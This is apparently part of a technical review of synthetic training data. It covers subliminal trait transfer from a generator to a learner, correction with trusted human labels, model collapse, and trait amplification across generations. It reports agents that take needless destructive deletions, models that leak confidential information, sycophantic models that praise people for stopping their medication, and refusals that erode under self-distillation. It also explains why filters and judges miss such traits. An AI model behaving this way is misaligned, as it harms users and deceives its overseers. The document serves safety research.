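Traits have also passed through data more realistic than number lists. Gisler and colleagues took a model with a strong preference for one animal, had it paraphrase sentences about other subjects, and kept only the paraphrases that a judge rated as faithful. Preference for dolphins was 19 points higher in learners trained on these paraphrases than in learners trained on a neutral generator's, and preference for eagles was 11 points higher. The effect was small or absent for three other animals. When the model that preferred dolphins paraphrased sentences that insulted them, learners' preference for dolphins still rose by 18 points.

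In *Subliminal Transfer of Unsafe Behaviors in AI Agent Distillation*, Dang, Xie and Younis (2026) studied agents that tend to delete things when a reversible action would do. A generator with this tendency wrote plans for tasks that never called for deletion, and a filter removed every plan that mentioned deletion. The researchers trained learners on the remaining plans, then gave them ambiguous tasks, such as dealing with a suspicious file. Control learners trained on data from generators without the tendency.

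| Learner's training data | Chose a destructive action first | Destroyed something when actions ran |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1.2% | 6.4% |
| From a generator trained on random harmless tasks | 16.4% | 5.4% |
| From a generator trained to take reversible actions | 6.9% | 11.2% |
| From the generator with the deletion habit | 35.5% | 33.9% |

The first column shows results from tasks where the agent only wrote a plan. Part of the rise in that column came from training on short plans, which taught learners to commit to an action at once, rather than from the generator's habit. In the second column, where agents could investigate before acting, most of this side effect disappeared but the effect of the habit remained.

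A second model checked the filtered plans for any hint of disposal and removed one of the 1,200, and transfer didn't fall. Dang and colleagues suggest that the filter itself might carry information, because it discarded far more of this generator's plans than of the controls'. The set of surviving tasks could then reflect the habit even though no surviving plan did. But transfer also occurred in larger models whose plans mostly passed the filter, so this can't be the only route.

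Removing the bad steps from a trajectory may help even less than removing whole examples. In *Filtering Harmful Actions Isn't Enough*, Dixit (2026) trained a Llama model on about 1,000 trajectories at a time and tested whether it would leak confidential information in a fictional workplace.

| Training data | Leaked information |
|---|---|
| None | 4.6% |
| Public tool-use dataset | 7.3% |
| Harmless trajectories by Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 11.0% |
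| Harmless trajectories by Gemini 2.5 Flash | 15.5% |
| Harmful Gemini trajectories with the harmful steps removed | 24.6% |
| Harmful Gemini trajectories, unedited | 24.9% |

Dixit concludes that the generator's intent is spread across the whole trajectory. But the leaking test used a single prompt, and deleting steps may make the trajectories strange in other ways. Still, a developer who finds harmful steps in a trajectory would do better to generate a new trajectory than to delete those steps.

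### What each precaution can do

The easiest precaution is to test the generator, before it produces any data, on the kinds of decision the learner will face. The tests should cover traits related to the one the developer is worried about. In *Cross-Trait Transfer in Subliminal Learning*, Zhao and Zhong (2026) found that a generator that preferred emerald could raise a learner's probability of answering "green" more than its probability of answering "emerald". In 75% of their cases, some other trait gained more than the generator's own. By analogy, an agent that learns from a generator with a habit of deleting files might instead become quick to close accounts.

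Using a generator from a different model family than the learner's usually weakens transfer but doesn't stop it. In Dang and colleagues' experiments, a Qwen learner trained on the Llama generator's plans chose destructive actions 25.5% of the time on average, up from 16.2%. Using a different family may help less when the learner trains on the generator's probabilities for every possible next word, as some on-policy methods do. Tang and colleagues found that traits passed this way in 26 of 30 pairs of different models. In 13 of the pairs, transfer was stronger from the unrelated generator than from one built from the learner's own base model.

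The evidence is mixed on whether rewriting the data with another model keeps a trait from reaching the learner. Hadley and Gultepe cite work in which paraphrasing destroyed the signal, but Dixit cites an experiment in which a trait survived a paraphrase of the whole dataset and passed between model families. The rewriter can also add its own traits, as the paraphrasing model did in Gisler and colleagues' experiment. Rewriting makes sense only with a model that has passed the same tests as the generator, and the developer still has to check the learner afterwards.

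A control dataset can show whether the generator caused the learner's behavior. The developer has a second generator answer the same requests in the same format, trains a second learner on those answers and compares the two learners. Without that comparison, Dang and colleagues would have attributed to the deletion habit an effect that partly came from the format of the plans. If both generators share a flaw, however, the comparison won't reveal it. One training run per dataset isn't enough either, since three runs of the main deletion experiment gave rates of 8.8%, 37.8% and 59.8%. Small differences also take many trials to detect, about 2,300 per learner to reliably tell a 1% rate from a 2% rate.

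Auditing the trained model is the most direct check because it doesn't depend on knowing how the trait reached the model, but the choice of tests matters. Scores on general safety benchmarks fell by similar amounts for all of Dixit's learners and didn't reflect their differences in leaking. Explicit rules can also hide a problem. The learners in Dang and colleagues' experiment mostly obeyed when a task forbade deletion, but showed the deletion habit when the task was ambiguous.

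Audit results also depend on the test prompt. The Qwen model that named wolves 50% of the time was tested with the system prompt used in its training. Without a system prompt, it named them only 13% of the time. An audit should include both the training prompt and the prompts that users will see and, if possible, measure the model's probabilities. In one of Feng's runs, the learner didn't name cats in sampled answers for the first thousand training steps, although the probability it gave to "cat" was already rising.

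Changing the training method is a less certain remedy. One proposed method keeps the learner close to its original outputs early in training, then gradually relaxes the constraint. It worked in small language models, but in Kitkana and Arora's digit experiment it lowered the learner's accuracy only from 55% to 49%.

### Choosing between a related and an unrelated generator

These results conflict with the case for using data from a generator in the learner's own model family, which is that such data tends to make the learner safer with less damage to its other abilities. A generator that is more similar to the learner produces wording that fits the learner better, but it also passes on its hidden traits more easily.

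The conflict is smaller when the answers come from a frozen copy of the learner. The copy has no traits that the learner lacks, so the only new things it can pass on are the effects of any guidance in its prompt. Training may reinforce faults the learner already has, but tests of the original learner can find those. Comparing the copy's behaviour with and without the guidance, on subjects the guidance doesn't mention, would show some of the guidance's side effects.

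The riskier choice of generator is a model that came from the same base as the learner but has since had other training. It might be a version from another project, or a more capable model whose behaviour nobody has examined closely. Its wording will probably fit the learner well, and any odd traits it has picked up since the two diverged can easily pass to the learner. This risk calls for the kind of care Anthropic took when it chose Claude Sonnet 4 over Claude Opus 4 as a generator.

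A practitioner could therefore start with the learner's own guided answers and use a sibling's only if those aren't good enough and the sibling has passed behavioural tests. If the sibling fails them, an unrelated generator with a better record is safer, even if the learner loses a few points on mathematics, because filtering can't be relied on to remove the flaws the sibling would pass on.

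## Using trusted human labels to measure and correct the errors

Choosing a generator carefully reduces the errors in synthetic data, but the developer still doesn't know how many remain. To measure them, the developer needs a trusted set, a small sample that careful people label and that the developer keeps separate from the generation process.

Suppose a generator writes 10,000 responses to users' requests and labels each one right or wrong. It labels 92% as right, but careful reviewers would pass only 85%. The expected error of such an estimate has two parts:

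expected squared error = bias² + σ²/N

The bias is the systematic gap, here 7 percentage points. σ² is the variance of a single label and N is the number of labels. The random part of the error is about 0.3 points with 10,000 labels and 0.03 points with a million, but the bias stays at 7 points. An estimate from 26 human labels would typically be at least as close to the truth.

### Why the usual intervals are too narrow

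Standard confidence interval formulas account only for random error, so an analyst who treated the generator's labels as real would report 92%, plus or minus 0.5 points.

An interval can be too narrow even when the generator has no bias, because the generator learned from a limited amount of real data. The variance rule for wholly synthetic datasets given earlier, T = (1 + 1/m)B − U, accounts for this. B is the variance between the estimates from the m datasets, and U is the average variance within them. The rule comes from *Multiple imputation for statistical disclosure limitation* (Raghunathan, Reiter and Rubin, 2003).

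*Practical data synthesis for large samples* (Raab, Nowok and Dibben, 2016) shows that B − U is, on average, the variance that comes from fitting the generator to limited real data. If B is 5, U is 2 and m is 10, then T is 3.5, but an analyst who treated one of the synthetic datasets as real would report a variance of 2.

Developers usually have one generator with fixed parameters, so they can't use this rule. Raab and colleagues also give rules for a single dataset, which Decruyenaere, Decruyenaere and colleagues (2023), in *The Real Deal Behind the Artificial Appeal*, write as

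corrected standard error = ordinary standard error × √(1 + k/n)

where k is the number of synthetic records and n the number of real ones. If a developer turns 400 real records into 40,000 synthetic ones, the ordinary standard error is ten times too small. The rule assumes that the generator's model has the right form, so it doesn't cover bias. It is also hard to apply to a language model, because nobody knows how many relevant real examples the model learned from.

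Decruyenaere and colleagues tested the correction on a census dataset of 45,222 people, which they treated as the whole population. They sampled 5,000 people, fitted a generator to them, had it produce 5,000 synthetic people, and repeated this 200 times. The table shows how often a 95% interval contained the true value.

| Data | Quantity | Ordinary interval | Corrected interval |
|---|---|---|---|
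| Real | Average age | 95.5% | – |
| Real | Effect of age on income | 98.0% | – |
| Statistical generator (Synthpop) | Average age | 83.5% | 95.0% |
| Statistical generator (Synthpop) | Effect of age on income | 70.5% | 87.0% |
| Neural network (CTGAN) | Average age | 12.2% | 13.2% |
| Neural network (CTGAN) | Effect of age on income | 59.4% | 77.2% |

The network's estimates of average age were only 1.6% too low on average, but the ordinary formula understated their standard error by 94%.

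In a simulation with invented patients, the ordinary formula understated the network's standard error for average age by more as the data grew, from 46% with 50 records to 79% with 5,000. The formula assumes that errors shrink with the square root of the sample size, but the network's errors shrank more slowly. The synthetic patients also showed almost none of the real effect of age on death. The similarity score used to tune the network barely reflected this because it compared one variable at a time. Decruyenaere and colleagues did not test language models, but they expect the same problems there because a generator trained to do well on one criterion can't be accurate about every quantity at once.

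*Debiasing Synthetic Data Generated by Deep Generative Models* (Decruyenaere, Dehaene and colleagues, 2024), a follow-up by some of the same researchers, describes how to correct one chosen quantity at a time. To correct an average, they generate a very large sample, compare its average with that of the real data, and add the difference to every synthetic record. A refusal is text, so a number can't be added to it, but a similar correction works on the labels.

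### Prediction-powered inference

Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2023), in *Prediction-Powered Inference*, start from an identity:

average human label = average generator label + average of (human label − generator label)

The developer estimates the first term on the right from the large set, where generator labels are cheap, and the second from the trusted set, where both kinds of label exist. Let f be 1 if the generator labels a response right and 0 if not, and let Y be the human label on the same scale. With N responses in the large set and n in the trusted set,

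corrected estimate = (1/N) Σ f + (1/n) Σ (Y − f)

Survey statisticians have long used this formula under the name "difference estimator".

Suppose people label another 400 responses from the same source as the 10,000, and the generator labels them too.

| | People label it right | People label it wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Generator labels it right | 81% | 9% |
| Generator labels it wrong | 2% | 8% |

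On these 400, the generator's figure is 90% and the human figure is 83%, so the generator's is 7 points too high. The generator's figure for the large set was 92%, so the corrected estimate is 92 − 7 = 85%.

The variance is the sum of two terms, one for each set. The difference between the two labels is non-zero for 11% of the responses and averages 7 points, so its variance is 0.11 − 0.07² = 0.105. The variance of the generator's labels on the large set is 0.92 × 0.08 = 0.074:

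standard error = √(0.105/400 + 0.074/10,000) = 1.64 points

The 400 human labels alone would give 83% with a standard error of √(0.83 × 0.17/400), or 1.88 points. The corrected 95% interval runs from about 82% to 88%. Almost all the remaining uncertainty comes from the trusted set, so labelling another million responses with the generator would hardly narrow the interval.

Angelopoulos and colleagues prove that such intervals are valid for large samples no matter how inaccurate the generator is. But an inaccurate generator can make the interval wider than one computed from human labels alone. If the generator and the reviewers disagreed on 22% of responses, equally often in each direction, the standard error would be about 2.4 percentage points.

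*PPI++* (2023) prevents this by giving the generator's labels a weight, λ:

tuned estimate = human average + λ × (generator average on the large set − generator average on the trusted set)

With λ = 0 the formula uses only the human labels, and with λ = 1 it is the original correction. The method chooses λ from the data and is essentially never worse than either. In the example, the best λ is about 0.67, which gives an estimate of 84.3% with a standard error of 1.57 points. About 570 human labels alone would give the same precision, so the generator's 10,000 labels help about as much as 170 more human labels would.

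### Adding wholly synthetic examples

Here the generator only labels responses that the developer already has. In *Valid Inference with Imperfect Synthetic Data*, Byun, Gupta and colleagues (2025) also use texts generated by a model. They show the model one real text at a time and ask for a new one like it, so every synthetic text is paired with a real one. The model then labels the synthetic text.

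Byun and colleagues combine the data using the generalised method of moments, a standard technique in economics. A moment condition is an expression that averages zero when a parameter has its true value. If θ is the average of Y, the expression is Y − θ. The synthetic data has a separate parameter, η, with its own moment conditions, so bias in the synthetic texts affects η rather than θ.

The synthetic data can still improve the estimate of θ. Suppose people pass 83% of the labelled real responses. The model passes 70% of their synthetic partners, but 72% of all the synthetic responses. The gap between 70% and 83% doesn't matter. The 2-point difference between the synthetic figures suggests that the labelled responses happened to be slightly harder than average. If real results typically move half as much as synthetic ones, the method raises the estimate from 83% to 84%. It calculates that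 fraction from the correlation between the partners' residuals, which are the amounts by which each text departs from its average.

The estimate becomes more precise only if the synthetic residuals help predict the real ones. If the two are unrelated, the method gives the synthetic data no weight, and with a large enough sample the estimate is no less precise than it would be without that data.

Byun and colleagues tried this with GPT-4o on four social science questions, such as whether hedging makes online requests seem more polite, and analysed each with two kinds of regression. Adding synthetic texts gave the lowest average squared error in all eight analyses, and reduced it by more than 50% when human labels were scarcest. The intervals remained valid in all eight and were narrower in seven. Adding the same synthetic texts to PPI++ helped only slightly in three analyses and not at all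 in five. Estimates from model output alone were badly biased. The guarantees hold only for large samples, so intervals may be too narrow when there are very few labels.

Most generators of safety data create fictional situations from a list of principles. These examples aren't paired with real cases, so a developer who wanted this benefit would have to generate each example from a particular real case.

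### What the correction can't fix

The trusted set has to cover the situations the developer wants to measure. If the 10,000 responses include agents' work on files but people labelled only chats, the formula applies the chats' error rate to the agents' work. Without trusted labels for that work, the developer has only worst-case bounds.

Even with a representative trusted set, an overall correction can hide a large error on one kind of request. Suppose 20 of the 400 responses answer veiled requests for stalking advice, and the generator passes 19 of them but people pass only 8. The generator's pass rate on these requests is 55 points too high, but the overall correction is still 7 points. Developers therefore need a separate correction for each kind of request they care about.

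The correction also moves the estimate toward the reviewers' judgments, which may be wrong. If a faulty guideline leads them to pass 3% of all responses when they should have failed them, the corrected pass rate will be 3 points too high, and the interval won't reflect this. The developer could use the same method to correct the reviewers' figure, by having a more careful panel judge 50 of the 400 responses and adjusting the figure by the average difference between the panel's judgments and the reviewers' on those 50.

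Angelopoulos and colleagues require the model to be independent of the trusted data. If a developer rewrites the generator's prompt until it agrees with the 400 human labels, and then measures its errors on the same labels, the generator will look more accurate than it is. The developer should set aside some labels for measuring errors and use only the others to revise the prompt.

Finally, correcting an average doesn't correct individual training examples. In the trusted set, people rejected a tenth of the responses that the generator had passed. Roughly 900 of the 9,200 responses it passed in the large set are therefore wrong, but the developer doesn't know which ones. A learner that trains on all 9,200 will learn from those errors, even if the developer has estimated their number accurately.

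### Correcting the training itself

Developers can apply the same subtraction to the loss, the measure of error that training reduces. This is easiest with preference data, where each label states which of two answers is better. Frankel, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *ABC-Align*, describe a family of such losses:

loss = L(human labels, trusted set) + λ × [L(generator labels, large set) − L(generator labels, trusted set)]

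The two terms in brackets have the same expected value, so the total is right on average however biased the generator is. Setting λ to 1 gives prediction-powered inference, and setting it to N/(N + n) gives a doubly robust loss.

When λ is 1, the two terms for a trusted example cancel if the person and the generator chose the same answer. If they chose differently, training pushes the learner towards the person's choice and away from the generator's. With 400 trusted examples and disagreement on 11%, the correction comes entirely from 44 examples, and the learner has to generalize from them to the generator's errors in the large set.

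"Doubly robust" more generally describes a method that needs only one of its two models to be correct. For example, the method in *Doubly Robust Alignment for Large Language Models* (Xu, Ye and colleagues, 2025) converges to the correct result if either its model of people's preferences or its model of the original system's answers is correct.

With so few trusted examples, the correction is noisy. Frankel and colleagues show that if a loss has no bias, the random error in each training step generally can't fall below S/n, however many examples the generator labels. S is the part of the noise in the human-labelled examples that the generator's labels don't explain. Their method therefore accepts some bias. It multiplies the human correction by a weight, a, whose best value with a very large synthetic set is

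a = B² / (B² + S/n)

Here *B* is the size of the bias that the generator's labels introduce into a training step. The value of *a* is close to 0 when the generator is accurate and close to 1 when it is badly biased. If *B*² equals *S*/*n*, then *a* is one half, and the expected squared error is half what it would be with either the full correction or no correction.

The method estimates these quantities during training. In tests that included training a 3-billion-parameter Llama model on preference data, it did better than earlier correction methods when human labels were scarce. But it could be risky for safety data, because B summarises the bias over all the examples. If a generator is accurate except on veiled requests, and these are 5% of the data, B may be small enough for the method to remove most of the correction that those requests need.

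The human labels may also concern a different model's answers. Xia, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *A Statistical Framework for Alignment with Biased AI Feedback*, handle this by reweighting the trusted pairs:

weight = [p(first answer) / q(first answer)] × [p(second answer) / q(second answer)]

p is the probability that the model behind the large set would write the answer, and q is the same probability for the model behind the trusted set. If the first model is twice as likely to write each answer, the pair counts four times. But if the trusted set has no answers of some kind, no weight can make up for them.

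In experiments on sentiment, summaries and short dialogues, the corrected training performed nearly as well as training on human labels alone. *DeDPO* (2026), which applies a similar correction to image generators, matched or exceeded training on a fully human-labelled set. These results concern general preferences, so they don't establish that the correction works for rare safety failures.

### How many trusted labels to collect

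The number of trusted labels depends on the precision the developer needs and on how well the generator's labels predict human ones. Chen, Guo and Li (2026), in *Power Analysis for Prediction-Powered Inference*, offer a rule of thumb for when the large set is much larger than the trusted one:

labels needed with the generator ≈ (1 − R²) × labels needed without it

R² is the squared correlation between the generator's labels and people's. At 0.9, the developer needs only a tenth as many human labels.

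R² can be low even when the rate of agreement is high. In the example, the generator and the reviewers agree on 89% of responses, but R² is only 0.31. The reviewers pass 83% of responses, so a program that passed every response would agree with them 83% of the time and provide no information. The generator passes 98% of the responses that the reviewers pass, but also 53% of those they fail.

The next table uses the full formula from Chen and colleagues with the rates in the example and 10,000 generator labels.

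| Half-width of the 95% interval | Human labels alone | With the generator's labels |
|---|---|---|
| 5 points | 220 | 150 |
| 3 points | 600 | 420 |
| 2 points | 1,360 | 970 |
| 1 point | 5,400 | 4,200 |

Detecting a change of a given size takes more labels than estimating a rate to within the same margin. To have an 80% chance of detecting a 3-point difference from a fixed target, the developer needs about 1,230 human labels, or about 880 if it also uses the generator's labels.

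R² isn't known in advance, so a developer can have people label about 100 responses as a pilot, estimate R² from those labels, and then decide how many more to collect. If R² is low, a better judge might reduce the number of human labels needed more than a larger synthetic set would.

These figures are for one overall rate, but each kind of request needs its own labels. If the trusted set has 20 veiled requests, the estimate that 40% of the responses are right has a standard error of about 11 percentage points, compared with about 5 for 100 requests. The developer could label 100 responses to veiled requests and 300 others, estimate each rate separately, and combine the rates, weighting each by how common that kind of request is in real use.

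Rare and serious failures need even more human labels. If people check 300 randomly chosen agent trajectories and find no destructive deletion, the developer can be 95% confident that the rate is below about 1%. Lowering that limit to 0.1% would take about 3,000 trajectories without a failure. The generator's labels could replace only some of that checking, because a generator that overlooks destructive deletions would label the trajectories containing them as safe.

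## Training each generation on the output of the last

Errors that survive filtering and correction can spread beyond one model. A developer may use one learner to generate training data for the next, which then generates data for the one after that. If each round loses some rare cases or adds small errors, the damage can accumulate, a process researchers call model collapse.

### Why repeated refitting loses rare cases first

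The simplest example is a bell curve. Draw 100 values from one, fit a new curve to them by maximum likelihood, draw 100 fresh values from the new curve, and repeat. The maximum-likelihood estimate of the variance is the average squared distance of the values from their own mean. That mean comes from the same values, so it lies a little too close to them, and the estimate is a little too small on average:

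expected new variance = (1 − 1/n) × old variance

With n = 100, each round multiplies the expected variance by 0.99. After 100 rounds, 0.99¹⁰⁰ or about 37% of it remains.

That figure is an average over many such chains, and a few chains with unusually high values pull it up. The median chain keeps only about 13% of the original variance. Dividing by 99 instead of 100 would remove the bias, but the median chain would still fall to about 36% because random errors also accumulate. The centre of the curve also drifts, typically by about 0.8 of the original standard deviation.

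The edges of the curve lose the largest proportion of their values. If the variance falls to 37% of its original level and the centre doesn't move, values more than one original standard deviation above the centre fall from 16% of the total to 5%. Values more than two original standard deviations above it fall from 2.3% to 0.05%, about a fiftieth of their former share.

The same thing happens to rare kinds of example. Suppose a generator reproduces the mix of its 1,000 training examples, and one of them involves a payroll folder. The chance that its next 1,000 examples include none is 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰, or 37%. Once payroll folders are missing from the data, later rounds won't produce them. After ten rounds, the chance that they have disappeared is 84%. A kind that started with 100 examples would typically still make up between 7% and 13% of the data after the same ten rounds.

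Many of the situations that matter most for safety are rare, such as when an agent is about to delete the only copy of something. If the model started failing one case in a thousand that it used to handle, its overall pass rate would hardly change.

### Keeping the original data

*AI Models Collapse When Trained on Recursively Generated Data* (Shumailov et al., 2024) made the problem widely known. It proves that collapse is inevitable for models that fit a bell curve or a set of simple categories when each generation learns only from the last one's output. It also reports collapse in a language model, whose ninth generation continued a passage about medieval church architecture with a list of jackrabbits that had different-coloured tails.

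Those results apply when the developer throws the old data away. *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?* (Gerstgrasser et al., 2024) studied what happens when the developer adds synthetic data to the original data instead, and proved that for linear models the error then stays below a fixed limit. Dey and Donoho (2024) found that this limit is often π²/6 times the error of a model trained on the original data alone.

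Amin, Bie and colleagues (2026), in *Learning from Synthetic Data*, derive the same number for the estimate of an average. Let V be the variance of an estimate from one batch of real data. Each later round adds an equally large batch from a model centred on the current estimate, and the new estimate is the average of everything so far. The batch added in round t makes up 1/t of the data, so its noise adds V/t² to the variance:

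V × (1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + …) → (π²/6)V ≈ 1.64V

| Data behind the estimate | Variance after 10 rounds | Variance after 100 rounds |
|---|---|---|
| Only the latest synthetic batch | 10V | 100V |
| The original real batch and every synthetic batch | 1.55V | 1.63V |
| The original real batch alone | V | V |
| A new real batch every round | 0.1V | 0.01V |

Keeping the original data prevents the runaway error in the top row. But the estimate is still worse than one made from the original batch alone, because the synthetic batches add noise and no new information.

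Selecting which outputs to train on can add information. *Escaping Collapse* (2025), an earlier paper from the same group at Google, uses the theory of boosting, which combines many weak learners into a strong one. It argues that even weak curation can keep a model improving as it trains on its own output, and that labelling effort helps most on the examples that are hardest for the model.

Some claims about what selection can achieve go too far. *Preventing Model Collapse via Contraction-Conditioned Neural Filters* (Han, Liang and colleagues, 2025) proposes a filter that selects synthetic samples that pull each estimate back towards one based on known good data. The abstract claims that the estimates converge even when the sample size stays constant, but the proof assumes that the noise in each round shrinks to zero, which normally requires growing samples.

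### What a stream of new real data can repair

Developers can also collect new real data between rounds. Wang, Niu and Li (2026), in *Can Generative Artificial Intelligence Survive Data Contamination?*, prove that a model then converges to the true distribution, provided that every round adds some real data and the training set keeps everything. After t rounds, the error is at most proportional to

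t^(−min(p, r))

Here r is the share of real data in each round's additions, and p describes how fast the learner improves with clean data, where its error on n examples is proportional to n^(−p). If p is 0.5, halving this upper limit on the error takes four times as many rounds when r is at least 0.5, and 1,024 times as many when r is 0.1. The actual error may fall faster than the limit.

They also fine-tuned a 125-million-parameter language model on Wikipedia text for 50 rounds. With purely synthetic data, the variety of its output fell almost to zero. With 10% real text in each round, variety held up and its predictions of unseen text kept improving.

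However, the real data have to be right. If every batch of real data has the same bias, the model converges to the biased distribution. A developer whose reviewers follow the same faulty guideline every year would get a stable model that has learned the guideline's mistake.

Amin and colleagues found a less comforting result for classifiers, whose errors can become permanent whenever the latest model supplies more than half of the training labels. In their example, a rare case has about a 37% chance of being absent from the first batch, in which case the learner has to guess its label and may be wrong. When the case does turn up later, its label comes from either the truth or the latest model, and nobody records which. Ordinary training adopts the majority label. If the model supplies 80% of the labels, their random-walk argument implies that the wrong label keeps its majority forever at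 least 60% of the time.

The two results seem to conflict, since one allows recovery with any share of real data and the other requires real labels to be common. This is probably because the learners differ. The model in Wang and colleagues' proof reproduces the whole mix of answers it sees, so a minority of right answers still affects the next round. The classifier always gives the majority answer, so all its new labels for the rare case are wrong. If so, a generator sampled at a temperature near zero is more likely to lock in a mistake, because it also gives mainly its most common answer.

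Other training methods avoid this problem. Amin and colleagues describe one in which the learner looks for labels that contradict the previous model. Those labels can't have come from that model, so they must be true labels, and they show where the model was wrong. The proof assumes that the true labels contain no errors. Even so, a developer can use the idea by recording the source of each label and giving extra attention to cases where a careful reviewer disagreed with the last model.

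Real data may also fail to help if it arrives after a model has stopped using the relevant variables. *Screening Collapse under Recursive Synthetic Data* (Zhang and Chen, 2026) studies procedures that first choose which variables to use and then fit a model. When model-written labels guide the choice, the selection can drift until the procedure drops important variables, and later refits cannot use them. Keeping real labels for a fixed share of cases reduces the problem. Accumulating old data avoids it only if the combined labels still rank the important variables high enough. A safety pipeline could similarly lose the field that records whether a nurse's identity has been confirmed.

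### Whether traits grow from round to round

A model's outputs can stay varied while its behaviour changes. *Iterative Finetuning is Mostly Idempotent* (Roe, Sanderson and colleagues, 2026) tracked seven traits over repeated rounds of training, including sycophancy (flattering agreement), hopelessness, misanthropy, mystical bliss, a superstitious belief in luck, and a form of misalignment instilled through risky financial advice.

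The researchers fine-tuned a model on a small set of examples that showed one trait. They then had it answer everyday requests for advice, trained a fresh copy of the original model on those answers, and repeated the cycle. GPT-4o-mini scored the trait's strength from 1 to 100 on 12 test questions. The researchers counted a run as amplification if its score in the fourth round or later was at least 15 points above the first trained model's.

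Under this supervised training, traits mostly held steady or faded. With enough data, bliss persisted for at least 20 rounds without growing. When a trait grew, small changes usually stopped it. The belief in luck grew strongly in some runs that started from 24 examples, but nearly vanished by the sixth round in runs that started from 26. Of 170 repeat runs that kept the same first model and changed only the later random choices, 43 showed amplification. When the researchers also retrained the first model, 1 of 170 did.

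Training on free-form documents gave similar results, with amplification in 12 of 270 trials. Amplification also tended to ruin the writing, and one model with a strong belief in luck ended up producing little except emojis. Sycophancy was a worrying exception, because the amplified models stayed fluent while praising people for stopping their medication or choosing essential oils over surgery.

Preference training, which paired a favoured answer from the latest model with a rejected one from the original, gave different results. When each round continued from the previous round's weights, the luck and bliss traits grew strongly, misanthropy grew moderately, and misalignment barely rose. The answers mostly stayed coherent, but their sentences became much shorter. When each round restarted from the original model, nearly all the growth disappeared. The one exception used a constant learning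 rate and a large dataset, and even then the trait stopped growing after the second round.

Something similar could happen if a company keeps updating one model on users' ratings and users reliably prefer flattery. But the experiments used small datasets and only 12 questions per trait, so they don't show how fast this would happen in a commercial system.

### Safe answers that led to unsafe models

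*Progressive Misalignment Can Emerge from Benign Recursive Self-Distillation* (Abdel Sadek, Di Gennaro and Yang, 2026) reports a much larger change. Like Fu and colleagues' OPSA, its method trains a model to behave without a cue in its prompt as it would with the cue. But the cue isn't a safety instruction, and the latest model replaces the frozen copy, so each step builds on the last.

The researchers used 20 harmful requests, all of which the original models answered safely. The cue was harmless, such as a word of praise or a remark about liking owls. They then measured how often the models complied with 440 other harmful requests.

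| Cue | Model | Compliance before | Compliance after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Word of praise | Phi-4 | 26% | 94% |
| Word of praise | Qwen3 | 31% | 97% |
| Remark about owls | Phi-4 | 26% | 89% |
| Comments from a simulated user who accepts refusals | Qwen3 | 31% | 64% |

These figures come from the version in which the model wrote its training answers with the cue in view. When it wrote them without the cue, the word of praise raised compliance to between 47% and 57%. With a control cue that told the model not to help, compliance stayed about the same or fell, so repeated training alone doesn't explain the rise. The models' scores on mathematics and instruction-following held up, so a developer who tracked only those scores would have missed the change.

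Across six sizes of Qwen3, larger models changed more. The smallest became slightly safer, while compliance in the largest, with 32 billion parameters, rose by 64 percentage points. Abdel Sadek and colleagues suspect that the cue slightly shifts the first few words of an answer, where a refusal usually begins, and that each step adds to the shift. The trained model differed from the original mainly in those first words, which fits this explanation but doesn't prove it.

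The table shows something close to the peak effect, because the researchers chose the stage of training at which compliance on a separate set of harmful requests was highest. They tested only two model families. Randomly generated harmless requests did not have this effect, although some specially selected ones did. The procedure had no judge to remove unsafe answers. A judge might have slowed the later stages, but there were no unsafe answers to remove at the start.

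### Fairness gaps and inherited traits

Repeated training can also worsen existing biases. Proskurina, Gourru and Velcin (2026), in *The Fairness Collapse Phenomenon*, trained a small Qwen model on short biographies from 28 professions, then on biographies it wrote itself. They measured how unequally it recognised men's and women's professions and combined the differences into a gap score, where lower is better. The table shows the results after five rounds, along with the model's scores on a general knowledge test.

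| Training data | Weights | Gap score | Knowledge test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real biographies only (start) | – | 13.2 | 42.1% |
| Real openings continued by the model | Restarted each round | 17.9 | 39.1% |
| Real openings continued by the model | Carried over | 19.4 | 32.1% |
| Biographies modelled on three real ones | Restarted each round | 18.9 | 37.3% |
| Biographies modelled on three real ones | Carried over | 13.5 | 24.6% |

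The gap still widened with the data that had real openings, even though people had written almost half of that text. Real text seems to help only if it contains the information that the model is getting wrong. The model in the bottom row had become so weak that it was guessing on the knowledge test, so its low gap isn't a good sign.

Proskurina and colleagues argue that unfairness appears before other signs of collapse. This is true of the first round with real openings, in which the gap score rose to 15.8 and the knowledge score barely moved, but by the fifth round the knowledge score had also fallen a long way. The usual measure of how well a model predicts text improved throughout, but the researchers computed it on each round's training data, which may have become easier to predict.

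Traits that don't show in the data can survive many generations too. Vo, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Slow Decay and Silenced Expression*, extended the owl experiment from subliminal learning to ten generations. Only the first model was trained on text about owls. Each later model was a fresh copy of the base model trained on number lists its predecessor generated. The first model mentioned owls in every test answer. The rate fell to 55.6% in the second generation and 21.1% in the tenth, while the original base model never mentioned owls in 300 answers.

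When the researchers removed the default system prompt, the tenth-generation models never mentioned owls, but their internal activity was still shifted in the direction associated with the trait. Adding the shift from one of these models to the base model made the base model mention owls even without the system prompt. So a trait can persist in a model even when it is absent from the model's answers in one setting.

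The three lineages aren't a random sample. The researchers chose two of them because their first models produced plenty of usable number lists. In another lineage, the first model wrote mostly words, which the filter removed, and the trait didn't pass on. Ten generations are also too few to tell whether the trait would eventually disappear.

### Does carrying over the weights explain the differences?

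Some of these experiments restarted from the original model in every round, and others kept training the same one. The comparisons only partly support the idea that carrying over the weights is what makes traits grow.

| Experiment | Restarted each round | Weights carried over |
|---|---|---|
| Preference training (Roe) | Little or no growth | Strong growth for some traits |
| Supervised training on hopelessness (Roe) | Growth in a few set-ups | Much the same |
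| Document training (Roe) | Growth in 12 of 270 trials | No clear growth in a smaller test |
| Fairness gap, real openings (Proskurina) | Wider | Slightly wider still |
| Self-distillation with a harmless cue (Abdel Sadek) | Not reported | Large rise in compliance |
| Owl preference (Vo) | Slow decline | Not tested |

Carrying over the weights isn't enough by itself, since it made little difference to supervised or document training. Wang and colleagues also carried over the weights of their small language model, which stayed stable with 10% real text.

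A better explanation is that growth needs both a push in the same direction every round and weights that retain the effect, though this is inferred from experiments that differ in many ways. Preference training supplies a push by rewarding the latest model's answers over the original's. In self-distillation, the push comes from the cue. Plain imitation has no such push because the learner is trained only to match the previous model.

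Suppose a trait starts with a score of 20 and each round of training raises it by 5 points. If the weights carry over, it reaches 70 after ten rounds. If each round restarts, the trait passes on only through the data, and copying loses some of it. If 80% gets through each time, the score levels off at 25, where the 5 points gained equal the 5 points lost. Without the push from training, the trait stays at 20 if the weights carry over and fades if each round restarts.

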